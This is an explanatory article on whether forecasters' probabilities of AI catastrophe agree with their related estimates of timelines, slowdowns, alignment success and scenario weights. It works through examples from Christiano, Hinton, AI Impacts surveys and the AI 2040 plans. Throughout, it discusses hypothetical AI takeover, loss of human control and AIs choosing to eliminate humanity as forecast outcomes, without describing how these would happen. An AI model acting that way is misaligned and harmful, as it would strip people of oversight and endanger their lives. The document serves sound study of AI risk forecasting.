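# When a Forecaster's Probability of AI Catastrophe Conflicts with Their Other Probabilities

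## What a probability of AI catastrophe is and which other probabilities it is tied to

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) stands for the probability of X. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community. AI researchers adopted the term, and newspapers began using it in 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

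People who state a probability of AI catastrophe often also estimate when powerful AI will arrive, how likely researchers are to make it safe, and how likely governments are to slow its development. Probability theory links these estimates, so once a person has stated enough of them, anyone can calculate others and compare the results with what that person said.

By autumn 2026 the term "P(doom)" was no longer used only by specialists. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hubinger: "we really do earnestly believe AI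 could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that this was his personal view, not a company figure. Hubinger later added that the risk from today's models remains low. The same week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In November Collins Dictionary put "P(doom)" on its list of new and notable words for the year.

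A person's headline estimate is the single figure they give for AI catastrophe, with whatever event, date and conditions they attach to it. Those details are easy to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's time frame as "next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the summary above it, which, read literally, makes the deadline about six years earlier. Hubinger wrote of the death of every human, while the Collins definition, reported in KSL's *Collins Dictionary chooses 'mogging' as its 2026 word of the year* (2026), concerns the collapse of civilization.

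### Why the number is a credence

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It cannot be a frequency, like the flight risk an airline estimates by counting departures and crashes, because there are no past superintelligent AIs to count. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the source of the definitions below, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it.

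Researchers and the public interpret a probability of AI catastrophe differently. Inside a lab, Axios observed, a 10% figure can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. If the speaker means the 10% as a credence, and not as a way of declining to answer, it has to be consistent with their other credences, whether it is based on statistics or a rough guess.

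Critics doubt that such numbers deserve much attention. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted with a new introduction in 2026, argues that they come from no validated model or method and may be no more than guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Hinton as saying that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Harford adds that the forecasts are hard to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, but if a forecast that everyone dies came true, nobody would be left to check it.

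These complaints are fair, but a forecaster can still test her headline estimate by comparing it with her other estimates. The comparison requires no track record or validated model, and she can do it right away.

### The rules that credences have to obey

Start with a list of possibilities that are mutually exclusive (no two can hold together) and jointly exhaustive (at least one must hold). If the questions are whether the world slows down AI development and whether AI causes a catastrophe, there are four: a slowdown and a catastrophe, a slowdown and no catastrophe, a catastrophe without a slowdown, and neither. The axioms of probability, for a finite list like this one, are three conditions on a person's credences:

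- No possibility gets a negative credence: P(w) ≥ 0 for every possibility w.
- The credences in all the possibilities add up to 1: P(w₁) + P(w₂) + … + P(wₙ) = 1.
- The credence in any broader claim A is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where A is true. So P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and slowdown) + P(catastrophe and no slowdown).

Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation violates the rules of probability, because the two must add up to 1, not 1.05. The rules also require that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A (P(A) ≤ P(B)). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who is more confident that George Eliot wrote over six novels than that she wrote over five. This violates the second rule, because if Eliot wrote more than six novels, she also wrote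 more than five.

The same ordering applies to forecasts of disaster. Harford reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. The forecasts give a chance of under 0.5% that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2030, under 5% that it does so by 2050, and 8.5% that a catastrophe from any cause happens by 2050. An AI catastrophe by 2030 is also an AI catastrophe by 2050, and an AI catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe from some cause. The probabilities rise in that order, as they have to if the size of the disaster is the same in each case.

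A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution can satisfy all of them. This definition is useful because nobody publishes a complete distribution; forecasters state only a few probabilities. Those probabilities are coherent if the missing ones can be filled in without breaking the rules of probability.

Coherence is a weak demand because it concerns only how a person's probabilities fit together, not how well they fit the evidence. In the critics' essay, two people announce an 80% probability that aliens will land within ten years. If they also give 20% to no landing in that time, their credences are coherent, but there is still no reason to believe them.

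### Conditional probability and the law of total probability

Most of the numbers around a headline estimate are conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B is true. To find it, set aside every possibility in which B is false and ask what share of the remaining probability belongs to A:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

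The standard coherence requirement for conditional credences is P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), though philosophers disagree about exactly what coherence requires of them. Forecasters most often use the rearranged form, P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B).

Conditional probabilities are easy to misread in two ways. One is to confuse P(A|B) with P(A and B). A forecaster may think catastrophe is 90% likely if a reckless project goes ahead but give the project only a 1% chance of going ahead. That route then adds only 0.9 percentage points to her overall probability of catastrophe. The other mistake is to read a conditional probability as a causal effect. If catastrophe is less likely given a slowdown than without one, the slowdown may reduce the risk, or slowdowns may tend to occur in worlds that were already safer.

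The law of total probability combines these pieces. In words, an event's probability is the average of its probabilities in each exclusive scenario, weighted by how likely the scenarios are. Write D for catastrophe and S for a slowdown. Every way for D to happen involves either S or not-S, and never both, so the third axiom gives

P(D) = P(D and S) + P(D and not-S).

Replacing each term on the right by its product form gives

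P(D) = P(S) × P(D|S) + P(not-S) × P(D|not-S).

With more than two scenarios, the sum has more terms. Since the result is an average, it must lie between the lowest and highest conditional probabilities, so a reader can tell that a headline probability outside that range is wrong without calculating the average.

### The other numbers a forecaster states

In June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published many linked estimates in one Astral Codex Ten post, *My AI Opinions*. He put his p(doom) at 20% and included most of the other kinds of estimates that forecasters tend to give.

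Alexander begins with a timeline, a probability distribution over when AI of a stated capability will arrive. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A timeline limits any headline probability that has a deadline. If a catastrophe requires AI of a certain power, the probability of catastrophe by some year is the probability that such AI arrives by then, times the probability of catastrophe by then given that it does. Suppose someone accepts Hubinger's figure, taking it as exactly 10%, but thinks there is only a 25% chance of sufficiently powerful AI within the decade. Their probability of catastrophe within the decade, given that the AI arrives, must then be 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%. This is an implied probability, which follows from the probabilities they have given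 even if they never stated it.

Next come the odds of success at alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Alexander asks about the first AIs to cross what he calls the point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the effort companies now make on safety, he puts the chance that those AIs will want to do so at 20%. Had companies done only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would say 50%. The tie to the headline is again the law of total probability, with success and failure as the two scenarios:

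P(D) = P(failure) × P(D|failure) + P(success) × P(D|success).

A forecaster should check how "doom" is defined before dropping the last term and treating the chance of failure as the chance of doom. In his post, Alexander estimates that if the AIs do not eliminate humanity, there is still a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed. This could happen, for example, through AIs loyal to a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Whether that 30% belongs in p(doom) depends on whether "doom" includes such outcomes.

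Many forecasters also give odds for a coordinated slowdown. Alexander gives 40% to the United States and China agreeing on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He had settled on a p(doom) of 20% before he thought a pause realistic, so he considers whether to lower it to 12%. That would be the right figure if the risk were 20% without a pause and zero with one (0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 0% = 12%). He stays at 20% because he thinks that pauses are more likely in worlds that are going well anyway, and that a pause would mostly postpone the danger, which doesn't lower a p(doom) without a deadline. He suspects that his figure is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below once he allows for the chance of one, and he rounds both to 20%. He also concedes that he may just be attached to the number.

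His reasoning shows why the odds of a slowdown constrain a headline probability only when combined with the probability of catastrophe if the slowdown happens and the probability if it does not. Some forecasters publish these conditional estimates. Others give only the difference between two such estimates, as Alexander does when he estimates a 20-percentage-point gap in p(doom) between having a really good, well-resourced alignment team and having a mediocre, rushed one. That gap doesn't determine either estimate, so to calculate a headline probability from it, a reader would also need at least one of the two estimates and the odds of getting each kind of team.

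### The example forecaster

Alexander's figures come with rounding and second thoughts, so it is worth having a simpler case. Imagine a forecaster who has stated four credences:

- A coordinated slowdown of AI development will happen: P(S) = 30%.
- Catastrophe, given a slowdown: P(D|S) = 10%.
- Catastrophe, given no slowdown: P(D|not-S) = 40%.
- Catastrophe overall, her headline estimate: P(D) = 15%.

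This example assumes that she holds all four probabilities at the same time and always means the same event, with the same deadline, by "catastrophe." None of the probabilities looks strange on its own. Her headline probability of 15% also passes the quick check, because it lies between 10% and 40%.

Now apply the law of total probability to the first three. She gives a slowdown 30%, so she must give no slowdown 70%, and

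P(D) = 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.03 + 0.28 = 0.31.

Her other numbers imply a 31% chance of catastrophe, about twice the 15% she states. Of 1,000 possible futures that she considers equally likely, 300 include a slowdown, and 30 of those end in catastrophe. The other 700 have no slowdown, and 280 of those end in catastrophe. That makes 310 catastrophic futures, but her stated probability implies only 150. The catastrophic futures without a slowdown exceed that number by 130 on their own.

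No probability distribution satisfies all four of her credences, so they are incoherent by the definition above. She could restore coherence by raising her headline probability from 15% to 31%, or by keeping it at 15% and changing at least one of the other three. The calculation does not determine which she should do.

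## When two stated numbers really contradict each other

The example forecaster's headline probability of 15% contradicts the 31% that her other numbers imply, but only because the example stipulates that all her numbers concern the same event and deadline and were given at the same time. Readers of published forecasts can seldom be sure of this.

By the definition of coherence, stated probabilities conflict only if no single distribution satisfies them all. We can check this by listing the possibilities, giving each an unknown weight, and writing every stated probability as an equation in those weights. If at least one set of weights obeys the axioms and solves every equation, the statements are coherent, even if that distribution is unreasonable or isn't the one the forecaster has in mind.

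Take two events, A and B. Suppose a forecaster gives A probability a and B probability b, and let x be the unknown probability of both. The four weights are:

- A and B: x
- A without B: a − x
- B without A: b − x
- neither: 1 − a − b + x

Suppose a forecaster gives one event probability a and another probability b, and let x be the probability that both happen. The four possible outcomes then have probabilities x (both happen), a − x (only the first), b − x (only the second) and 1 − a − b + x (neither). None of these is negative as long as x is at least 0, at least a + b − 1, and no greater than a or b. Such an x exists for any a and b between 0 and 1, so two probabilities for events with no logical connection cannot contradict each other, even if they look odd together.

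Two numbers can contradict each other only if the events are linked in a way that rules out at least one of the four possibilities. If A cannot happen without B, then a − x must be zero, so a cannot exceed b. If A and B exclude each other, x is zero and a + b cannot exceed 1. If "A" and "B" are two names for one event, a and b must be equal. A critic who alleges a contradiction has to establish such a link by checking the event, deadline and conditions behind each number. The critic also has to check whether one person held both numbers at the same time and as the same kind of opinion.

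### Different events, deadlines and conditions

Geoffrey Hinton's best-known estimate has been reported for two different events. TechSpot quotes him as giving "a 10 to 20 percent chance that these things will take over". He called this a wild guess and set no deadline. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports the same range for human extinction within three decades. These claims differ because AI systems could take over and leave people alive, or take over in fifty years.

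If one event can happen only when another does, it can't be the more probable of the two. For example, if AI can wipe out humanity only by taking over, extinction within three decades can't be more probable than takeover at any time. Giving the same range for both meets that condition. According to International Business Times, Hinton's remark to the BBC in September 2026 was about AI killing all humans within a decade. A 10% chance within ten years is compatible with 10–20% within thirty, since a later deadline can't lower the probability. It would be hard to show a contradiction from that remark anyway, because a person can call several different numbers not unreasonable.

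Lists of p(doom) figures hide these differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, far above Hinton, and then warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Christiano puts the chance that most humans die at 20%, so on a list restricted to mass death he would be at the top of Hinton's range.

The conditions attached to an estimate matter just as much. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two estimates of the probability of human extinction: about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure, which comes from a press report, assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade has no such condition.

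These are different people, so they can disagree with one another but not contradict themselves. Suppose, though, that one person held both Williams's 70% and Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10%. Extinction within three years is also extinction within ten. Writing R for "no regulation and no slowdown",

0.10 ≥ P(extinction within 3 years) ≥ P(R) × 0.70,

so P(R) can be at most 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. She could hold both numbers without contradiction, provided she was at least 86% confident of regulation or a slowdown.

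Even one word added to a question can make two answers hard to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard. The survey reused a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers but added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. The audience's median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. The paper lists the added word as one likely cause of the difference, along with the self-selected audience, the different answer format and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

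### Christiano's estimates of 2023

People kept asking Christiano, who later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, for the probability of a really bad outcome. The answer depended on which outcome they meant, so in April 2023 he published a set of estimates. He particularly wanted to separate the risk of people dying from the risk of them surviving into a bad future.

| Event | Estimate | Parts |
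|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those AIs go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

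He used "powerful" to mean powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. The ten years start when someone builds such AI, so none of these figures has a calendar deadline.

Adding up the three headline figures would give 88%, but that counts a takeover that kills most people three times. The way to apply the test is to divide the future into outcomes that don't overlap:

- takeover, and most humans die within the ten years: 11%
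- takeover, but most humans don't die in that time: 11%
- no takeover, but most humans die: 9%
- no takeover and no mass death, but an irreversibly damaged future: 15%
- none of these: 54%

The five probabilities add up to 100%. The two takeover outcomes total 22%, the two with mass death total 20%, and the first four total 46%. A single distribution reproduces all three of his headline figures, so they are consistent with each other.

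The figures add up, but their time limits don't quite match. Christiano's 46% has a ten-year limit, yet it includes his whole 22% for takeover, part of which he described as happening "some day further down the line". The two are strictly consistent only if he gives no probability to a takeover after the ten years. When a reader asked, he replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. If three of the 22 points were for later takeovers, the 46% would have to drop to 43%, or one of its other parts would have to grow.

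Because of the same difference in deadlines, dividing Christiano's 11% by his 22% doesn't give his overall probability that a takeover would kill most people. The result, 50%, covers only deaths within ten years. As one reader noted, if he gave another 3% to takeovers that kill most people later, the overall probability would be 14/22, or 64%.

Christiano also counts the full 9% toward an irreversibly damaged future and calls it "additional extinction probability". But the 9% is his probability that more than half of humanity dies without a takeover, and the survivors could recover. He conceded that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two probabilities were close.

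He also said the estimates allow for the efforts people will make to prevent disaster, so they don't conflict with the higher figure he gave for a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover.

Christiano also warned that he gives different numbers on different days, sometimes because of new evidence but usually because they are an imprecise measure of a shifting belief. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He asked readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures", and the 46% looks precise only because it is a sum. A mismatch of a few points is therefore weak evidence of confusion.

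If Christiano said 50% on Monday and gave component estimates on Tuesday that implied 33%, the two statements would show that his credence moves without new evidence. That is a fault, but it doesn't show that his credences were incoherent at either time. Statements made years apart are even weaker evidence of incoherence. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Even if that doesn't fit his 2023 figures, he was free to change his mind.

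### A forecaster's own view and her view all things considered

A person asked for a probability can report her own view, meaning what her own arguments and models suggest, or an all-things-considered estimate, which also takes account of other people's opinions and possible flaws in her model. Both are probabilities of the same event, D, but they rest on different evidence. The first is P(D | my arguments) and the second is P(D | my arguments and what others think), so the rules of probability don't require them to be equal.

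Hinton gave both in a question-and-answer session in June 2024. He said that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%, but that he doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. A plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know", he went on, is 10 to 20%. Simple averaging shows how the two can fit together. Suppose his own view is 55%, the people he respects average 5%, and he gives his own view one-fifth of the weight:

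0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 11% + 4% = 15%.

The weights here are invented, and averaging is only one way to take others' opinions into account. "I don't say that" could as easily mean that he is being tactful in public as that his belief has changed. But he said that the lower range includes others' opinions, so the natural reading is that the two figures are different kinds of estimate.

Reports of his views don't always distinguish his personal estimate from his adjusted figure. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the figure of more than 50% as a personal estimate. TechSpot and The Conversation give 10–20% without saying which kind it is. It is probably his adjusted figure, since the range is the same, but nothing he says in either article confirms this. A reader who saw both numbers could easily think they contradict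 each other.

The same distinction might reconcile the forecaster's 15% headline with her 31%. Perhaps her own model gives 31%, and her colleagues average 7%. If she gives her own model a third of the weight and her colleagues' average the rest, the result is (31% + 2 × 7%) / 3 = 15%.

However, if 15% is her all-things-considered estimate, she must also have all-things-considered estimates for the slowdown and for catastrophe with and without one. The two catastrophe estimates, weighted by the chances of a slowdown and of no slowdown, have to average to 15%. If she changes the total out of respect for her colleagues, she has to change at least one of the three estimates behind it. She could, for instance, keep both conditional probabilities and raise her chance of a slowdown from 30% to about 83%. If she won't change any of the three, and says that they too are all-things-considered, her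 numbers still contradict each other.

### Why a survey median doesn't show that anyone is incoherent

The clearest published case of probabilities in the wrong order comes from a group. AI Impacts, a research organization, surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its 2023 survey, in which random subsets of the respondents received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named or the deadline. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) also gives the rounded share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more.

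| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Extinction through loss of control of AI systems can't be more probable than extinction through AI advances of any kind, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists could also use AI to design a virus, for example. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high. In 2022 the medians were also 5% for AI advances of any kind and 10% for loss of control, from much smaller groups of 149 and 162. Answers to the question with a 100-year deadline were consistent with answers to the question without a deadline, since the median was the same and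 the mean was lower with the deadline.

Each respondent saw only one of the three questions, so nobody in the survey gave loss of control a higher probability than AI advances in general. The 5% and the 10% came from different people, who may disagree with each other.

Part of the gap between the medians is also an artifact of people answering in round numbers. Many people answer such questions with 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes half. Here that share went from 47% to 51%.

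Still, chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the 3.2-point gap between the mean answers is about 2.7 times its standard error, which would be rare if the wording made no difference. Since the groups were random, this is evidence that the same population gives higher answers when the question mentions a failure of control. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. Or some people may read the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans couldn't control AI, a conditional probability that could be higher without contradiction.

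So some researchers would probably have given the narrower question a higher number than they gave the broader one, if they had been asked it instead. But the survey doesn't show which ones, and the answer a person would have given to a different question isn't a second credence that she holds. If she saw both questions together, she might immediately give the narrower one a probability no higher than the broader one's.

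If every respondent had answered both questions, the reversal would have been more damaging. When each person gives the narrower event no more than the broader one, the medians must come out in that order too, so a reversal would mean that at least one person had broken the rule or misread a question. Medians don't respect the addition rule in the same way, though. Imagine three people estimating the chance of extinction, of some other AI catastrophe, and of either:

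| | Extinction | Other catastrophe | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 30% | 31% |
| Ben | 30% | 1% | 31% |
| Cleo | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 31% |

Each of the three forecasters' probabilities add up correctly, but the group's medians are far from adding up. Group medians are therefore a poor basis for checking coherence, even when the same people answer every question. Means do add up correctly in that case.

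AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the broad question a median of 10%, up from 5%, and a mean of 18.3%. The pooled mean for all three wordings was 18.2%, from 1,489 answers. Portfolio gives no separate median for loss of control, and the pooled mean doesn't show whether the reversal recurred, because a higher average for loss of control and a lower one for the 100-year question could cancel out. The reversal would recur in the medians only if the narrower question had a median above 10%.

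The same survey shows how little a median reveals about any one person. A quarter of respondents were at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

### Incoherent or merely implausible

A forecaster's numbers can be coherent and still imply another number that is hard to believe. Critics often mistake this for a contradiction. For example, the person mentioned earlier who held both Hubinger's 10% and Williams's 70% is committed to at least an 86% chance of regulation or a coordinated slowdown. A critic may find that absurdly optimistic, but her two numbers are consistent because a probability distribution exists that satisfies both.

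The critic can show a contradiction only by adding a premise, for example that the chance of no regulation and no slowdown is at least 50%. Extinction within three years would then have a probability of at least 0.50 × 0.70, or 35%, which exceeds the 10% the forecaster allows for the whole decade. But the forecaster can reject the critic's premise and keep her numbers. A reader's objection that Vitalik Buterin's figures made early extinction too large a share of doom was also a charge of implausibility.

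Even a strict charge of contradiction needs premises about what words mean, such as that an extinction caused by loss of control is an extinction caused by AI. Those premises are usually safe, because a forecaster who denied them would be talking about something else. Problems arise when someone treats a claim about the world as a definition.

The 2023 survey contains a good example, this time with two answers from each person. Every participant received one of the three extinction questions and a question about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the second question, participants had to assume that such machines will exist and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, well below the 16.2%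 for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances.

Those averages look inconsistent. Let H stand for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, E for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, and X for an extremely bad outcome. Suppose that E can't happen without H, and that E always counts as X. Then

P(E) = P(H) × P(E|H) ≤ P(E|H) ≤ P(X|H).

On those two premises, nobody should give a higher number to the extinction question than to the category of extremely bad outcomes. If everyone's answers followed this order, the means would too. The group that answered the extinction question was a random subset of the participants, so some people almost certainly gave extinction the higher number.

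But a researcher can reject the premise that only high-level machine intelligence could cause extinction. AI that can't do every job might still help someone engineer a deadly virus, and 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make such tools deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. A researcher could therefore put extinction at 16% overall and at 9% given high-level machine intelligence, if she thinks the danger is greater if such machines never arrive. That view is strange, because it implies that extinction is less likely with the most capable AI, but it is coherent. An argument against it has to be about AI and viruses, since the probabilities are consistent.

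## Comparing the headline number with estimates for separate scenarios

For the example forecaster two scenarios were enough, because a slowdown either happens or doesn't. Published forecasts often distinguish five or six scenarios and attach no number to some of them. The check is the same however many there are:

1. Fix the catastrophe and its deadline, and keep both the same throughout.
2. List scenarios of which exactly one will come true.
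3. Give each scenario a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.
4. Average the risks of catastrophe in the scenarios by the law of total probability, and compare the result with the headline.

The list of scenarios takes the most care because the scenarios can overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn of this overlap among three outcomes: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but never regain influence over civilization's course. As with Christiano's estimates, a forecaster has to separate the outcomes before adding their probabilities. She can do this by counting each possible future only under its worst outcome.

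Lists of policies have the same problem. A government might try to negotiate a slowdown, fail, and then sabotage its rival's data centers, so "seeks a deal" and "resorts to sabotage" can both happen in the same future. The list also needs an entry for everything the forecaster hasn't thought of, because otherwise her probabilities add up to 100% only by leaving those possibilities out.

### What follows when some of the numbers are missing

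Take one scenario with probability w and a risk of catastrophe r. Let q be the risk in all the other scenarios taken together, and h the headline. Then

h = w × r + (1 − w) × q.

Any three of these numbers determine the fourth (as long as w isn't 0 or 1, and r and q differ). If the missing one is q, for example,

q = (h − w × r) / (1 − w).

Suppose the example forecaster recalculates her 10% estimate for catastrophe given a slowdown from her other numbers. Her headline probability of catastrophe is 15%, and she gives a 70% chance of no slowdown and a 40% risk of catastrophe in that case. Her estimate given a slowdown would have to be (0.15 − 0.70 × 0.40) / 0.30, or about −43%. Probabilities can't be negative, so she can't make her numbers consistent by changing that estimate alone. If she keeps the 10% and recalculates the 40% instead, she gets (0.15 − 0.30 × 0.10) / 0.70, or about 17%, which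 is possible.

The values of w and r alone limit the headline. Since q lies between 0 and 1, h is at least w × r and at most w × r + (1 − w). A forecaster who puts the chance of no slowdown at 70%, and the risk of catastrophe in that case at 40%, needs a headline between 28% and 58%, whatever she thinks the risk would be with a slowdown. A reader checking whether a headline is too low should therefore start with the scenario that contributes the most risk, because its contribution alone may exceed the headline.

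If a forecaster doesn't say how likely each scenario is, her headline number only has to fall between her lowest and highest scenario estimates, and that range can be wide. Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, described five "plans" for how seriously the world takes the danger. They run from Plan A, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, to Plan E, with almost no dedicated effort. He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Someone who accepts those figures and thinks the five plans cover every possibility could give any headline number from 7% to 75% without contradiction.

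Her headline number would still limit the weights. With a headline number of 50%, she could give Plan A a weight of at most (75 − 50) / (75 − 7), or about 37%, and only if she gave Plan E all the rest.

### Kokotajlo's 70% and Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. In July 2026 the group published a scenario in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown, and superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans in every field) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls this scenario, "Plan A", a recommendation and not a prediction. The group therefore doesn't contradict itself by describing a future that goes well while mostly expecting one that doesn't.

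Kokotajlo's most recent headline estimate is 70%, from an interview released on 13 July 2026. Two weeks later he recorded another. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He has not stated the risk without the plan as a number, but the formula for q supplies it:

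- if the plan has a 5% chance: (0.70 − 0.05 × 0.15) / 0.95 = 73%
- if the plan has a 20% chance: (0.70 − 0.20 × 0.15) / 0.80 = 84%

The 5–20% range covers several authors' estimates, and Kokotajlo's own could be anywhere in it, so his implied risk without the plan is between 73% and 84%.

In the second interview, Kokotajlo also said that AIs turning on us is "more likely than not under current conditions". This is consistent with his headline number of 70%, because "more likely than not" means only that the probability is above 50%. A critic who took the phrase to mean about 55% and applied it to every future without the plan would calculate a headline number of at most 53% and accuse him of contradicting himself. The accusation would be wrong because Kokotajlo never gave the 55% figure it relies on.

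It is less clear whether the numbers concern the same event. The blurb for The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), the episode with the 70% figure, describes it as the chance that AI leads to human extinction. In *Don't misread what the 70% means*, Hamamoto (2026) says that this is wrong, that Kokotajlo corrected himself during the interview, and that the figure covers any very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, including but not limited to extinction. If so, the 70% refers to the same event as Kokotajlo's remark about AIs turning on us. "Total catastrophe" might be narrower, in which case the risk of a takeover under Plan A would be above 15%.

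The implied risk without Plan A depends little on the 15% estimate, because the plan has such a small weight. That risk would be at most 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5%, if catastrophe were impossible under the plan, and at least (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 62.5%, if catastrophe were certain under it. So Kokotajlo's estimates imply a risk well above one half without the plan, as long as he gives the plan no more than a 20% chance and Hamamoto interprets the 70% correctly.

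### The other plans in *AI 2040*

"No Plan A" covers very different futures. Eli Lifland, another co-author, wrote a supplement that compares the plans one by one. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the supplement's estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. Subtracting each estimate from 100% gives the chance of a takeover.

| Plan | Odds that it happens, across five authors | Lifland's chance of takeover if attempted from early 2029 |
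|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 28% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 55% |
| C: the leading lab spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 60% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 75% |
| Other, including an indefinite halt | the remainder | no estimate |

The odds for Plan A, 3–15%, are a little lower than the 5–20% that 80,000 Hours gives, perhaps because the 80,000 Hours range includes deals "something like" the plan. With odds of 3–15%, Kokotajlo's implied risk without the plan would be 72–80%.

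Readers of a table like this can easily mistake a conditional probability for an overall one. Hamamoto admits he did this in the first version of his article, which presented the supplement's 42% chance of a great future under Plan A as the team's estimated chance of success. If the plan has a 3–15% chance of happening, the chance that it happens and leads to a great future is about 1–6%.

The table implies that Lifland's overall chance of takeover could be anything from 34% to 80%. He gives Plan D a weight of 25%, and the calculation allows his other weights to be anywhere in the authors' ranges. Most of the uncertainty comes from "Other", the only scenario without a risk estimate. It could have as much as 46% of the total weight, and its risk could be anything from zero to certainty.

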